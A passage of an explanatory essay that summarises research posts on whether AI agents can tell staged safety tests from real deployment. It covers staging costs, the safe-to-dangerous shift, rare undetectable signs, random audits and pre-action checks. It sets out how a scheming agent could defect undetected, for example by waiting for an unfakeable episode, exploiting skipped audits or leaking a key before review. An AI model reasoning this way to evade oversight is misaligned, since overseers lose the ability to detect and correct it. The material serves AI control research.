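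Kovařík and his co-author expect powerful agents to meet such situations because companies build these agents for important work. They conjecture that the most important situations are also the most expensive to stage, but they have no formal account of how the cost grows with task complexity.

OpenAI's replays suggest that how hard a situation is to stage depends heavily on who is testing. One of the post's examples of a hard-to-stage situation is work on the next generation of AI inside a leading company. An outsider would have to invent the company's code, data and messages, but OpenAI had them and could simulate thousands of its own staff's coding sessions. The post already describes tests built from the tester's own real work as the most promising countermeasure.

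Researchers still have to isolate such tests from the real world. A researcher might test whether a model would sabotage a grant proposal by giving it one the researcher has already submitted. But the deadline has passed by then, and the researcher has to hide the confirmation email and the status page on the funder's website. For a complicated task with high stakes, hiding this kind of evidence could take as much work as inventing the scenario.

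The post considers other replies:

- **Give the agent less information.** If overseers withhold internet access only in tests, then having access proves that the situation is real. They would have to withhold it in real use too, and the most valuable tasks are often the ones that need the most information.
- **Put test-like flaws into real use.** Overseers can copy only the flaws they know about, and cannot safely corrupt information that the task depends on.
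- **Ask the agent not to investigate.** Overseers could treat unnecessary probing as a warning sign. Kovařík and his co-author think this worth trying, but a hard task may reveal that it is real to an agent that never went looking.
- **Read the agent's internal states.** Tools that could reliably detect this kind of reasoning could probably detect bad aims directly, and overseers would then depend much less on tests.

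### Cheaper fakes and later tests

Readers of the post also objected that evaluators need not build the whole scene in advance. They could generate it as the agent explores, and return to an earlier point whenever the agent notices a contradiction. Vojta Kovařík replied that in a complex scene the agent would notice contradictions constantly, that a contradiction might involve something from much earlier, and that the agent might become suspicious without showing why. He expected evaluators to end up building large parts of the scene anyway. Nobody has measured how much work this takes, and it will probably take less as simulating models improve.

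The other objection was that the agent cannot be sure of the year. A scene that would be expensive to stage in 2026 might be a cheap test in 2032, run on a model whose training data stop in 2026. Kovařík answers that an agent with a real chance to take over in 2026 can ignore this possibility, because if it acts and succeeds, nobody will be running tests on it in 2032.

This answer works only for harm on that scale. If an agent diverts a payment or leaks a key, its overseers can still run tests for years, and one of those tests could recreate an old situation that has become easy to copy. A test in 2032 still cannot undo a leak in 2026, so the overseers can use it only to threaten the agent with some later loss.

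### Tests have to be safe

A forum post called *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on cost. Overseers who test an untrusted agent have to limit the damage it can do. But to get useful work from it, they have to give it some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. An agent that can tell whether its actions would have dangerous effects can use that danger as a sign that the situation is real. It only needs to recognise some of these cases that are also good opportunities.

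Measuring the agent's awareness runs into the same difficulty, because overseers cannot observe how it behaves in dangerous real use without putting it there. One reader proposed comparing a fake test with a fake deployment, but noted that both would be safe, so a clever agent could correctly treat both as tests. The comparison would help only if overseers could argue that the two fakes were easier to tell apart than real tests and real use. A single overlooked clue, such as the date, could make that argument wrong.

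Another reader suggested a series of tests ranging from obvious to very realistic. If the agent stopped recognising them partway through, overseers could have more confidence in the more realistic tests after that point. An agent that foresaw the experiment could pretend to stop recognising them, though that is harder than recognising a test. A third idea was to start from a previous model's real sessions and fake the tools' responses, much as OpenAI does. The reply was that companies may use the new model in ways they never used the previous one.

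A follow-up post, *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, proposes that people take the agent's place. A trusted team, helped by language models, would work both in realistic copies of the tests and in settings where its actions could do real damage, and try to tell the two apart. The overseers would also train a classifier on records of the team's work. If neither the team nor the classifier could tell the difference, an agent of roughly human ability probably could not either.

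The proposal is expensive and has an acknowledged gap. Language models can infer a surprising amount about a text's origin from small details, and an agent might use these inferences to decide where to look next. The classifier can make the same inferences, but only from what the human team chose to explore. The post limits its claim to agents around the level of human experts, and does not claim to rule out every strategy such an agent might use.

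### One opportunity in a billion

A reader of the follow-up post objected that the agent may need to act only once. It can wait for whichever of a billion real episodes would be hardest to fake. Overseers cannot learn from a much smaller number of tests how convincing that episode will be.

The threshold supports this objection. Suppose one real episode in 100 million contains a sign that no test could reproduce. In a billion episodes, the agent gets about ten safe opportunities to defect. A sample of a million real conversations has only a 1 per cent chance of including the sign. The sign raises the agent's AUROC above 0.5 by only five billionths. A replay could therefore match real traffic perfectly on every measure reported so far and still leave enough safe opportunities for an agent that needs to defect only once.

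*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, a companion to the post on staging costs, argues that an agent that sometimes recognises real use can pass every test, as in the example of the coding assistant with decisive signs. To prevent this completely, overseers would need to match every situation the agent will meet in use with a test that looks the same to it.

More realistic tests are still useful. They catch less careful agents and remove the frequent, moderately good signals that an agent needs if it must defect hundreds of times in a few days.

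### When a real situation may still be audited

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that real episodes are not audited. That holds for staged tests, but not when overseers audit real episodes at random. Nobody has to stage an audited episode that is real, but it is just as dangerous as the unaudited ones. If the overseers randomly choose which episodes to audit after the agent has acted, an agent that is certain its situation is real can still only guess whether they will audit it.

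The companion post partly concedes the point, saying that a strategic agent should care less about whether it is in a test than about whether an action could backfire and how much it would gain. One reader thought this made a separate idea of deployment awareness unnecessary. An agent might change its behaviour in response to something narrower, such as working at the Los Alamos laboratory, because it expects to get away with more there. Researchers could then show that the agent cannot recognise deployment in general and still miss the danger.

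Vojta Kovařík and his co-author suggest that agents could reason in the same way about the resources that monitoring requires, though they expect monitoring to be practical more often than staging. For random audits, the relevant resource is the auditors' time. If a company audits every kind of episode at the same rate, an agent gains nothing by estimating how long an audit would take. If overworked auditors skip the longest episodes, the agent can infer that those are safe to defect in. It can also defect in work where auditors are unlikely to recognise it, such as the post's example of a 100-page business strategy that subtly increases the agent's influence.

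### When the harm comes before the audit

Random audits of real episodes do not prevent harm that is complete before an auditor looks. If an agent needs only one defection, such as publishing a secret key, and the audit happens the next day, the agent succeeds every time.

The threat of a later penalty might still deter the agent, unless a single act would put it beyond its overseers' reach.

The arguments about cost and safety still apply to this agent. Of the checks considered so far, only tests before release could reveal its intentions before it does any harm, and it can tell that those tests are over when it meets a situation that nobody could have staged. Auditing a larger share of episodes after the fact or making the average test more realistic would not change the outcome.

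The overseers would have to act before the harm is complete. They could require several separate steps for anything irreversible, as the bank with the $1,000 limit did, so that an audit can finish between them. Or they could check every dangerous action before it takes effect. Those checks have to be fast enough for the work and good enough to recognise the harm. The post on staging costs points out that any interference in a live voice call has to happen in real time, which rules out checks that need long deliberation. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* warns that if the overseers have no trusted model to do the checking, safe use could cost as much as having a person review every action.
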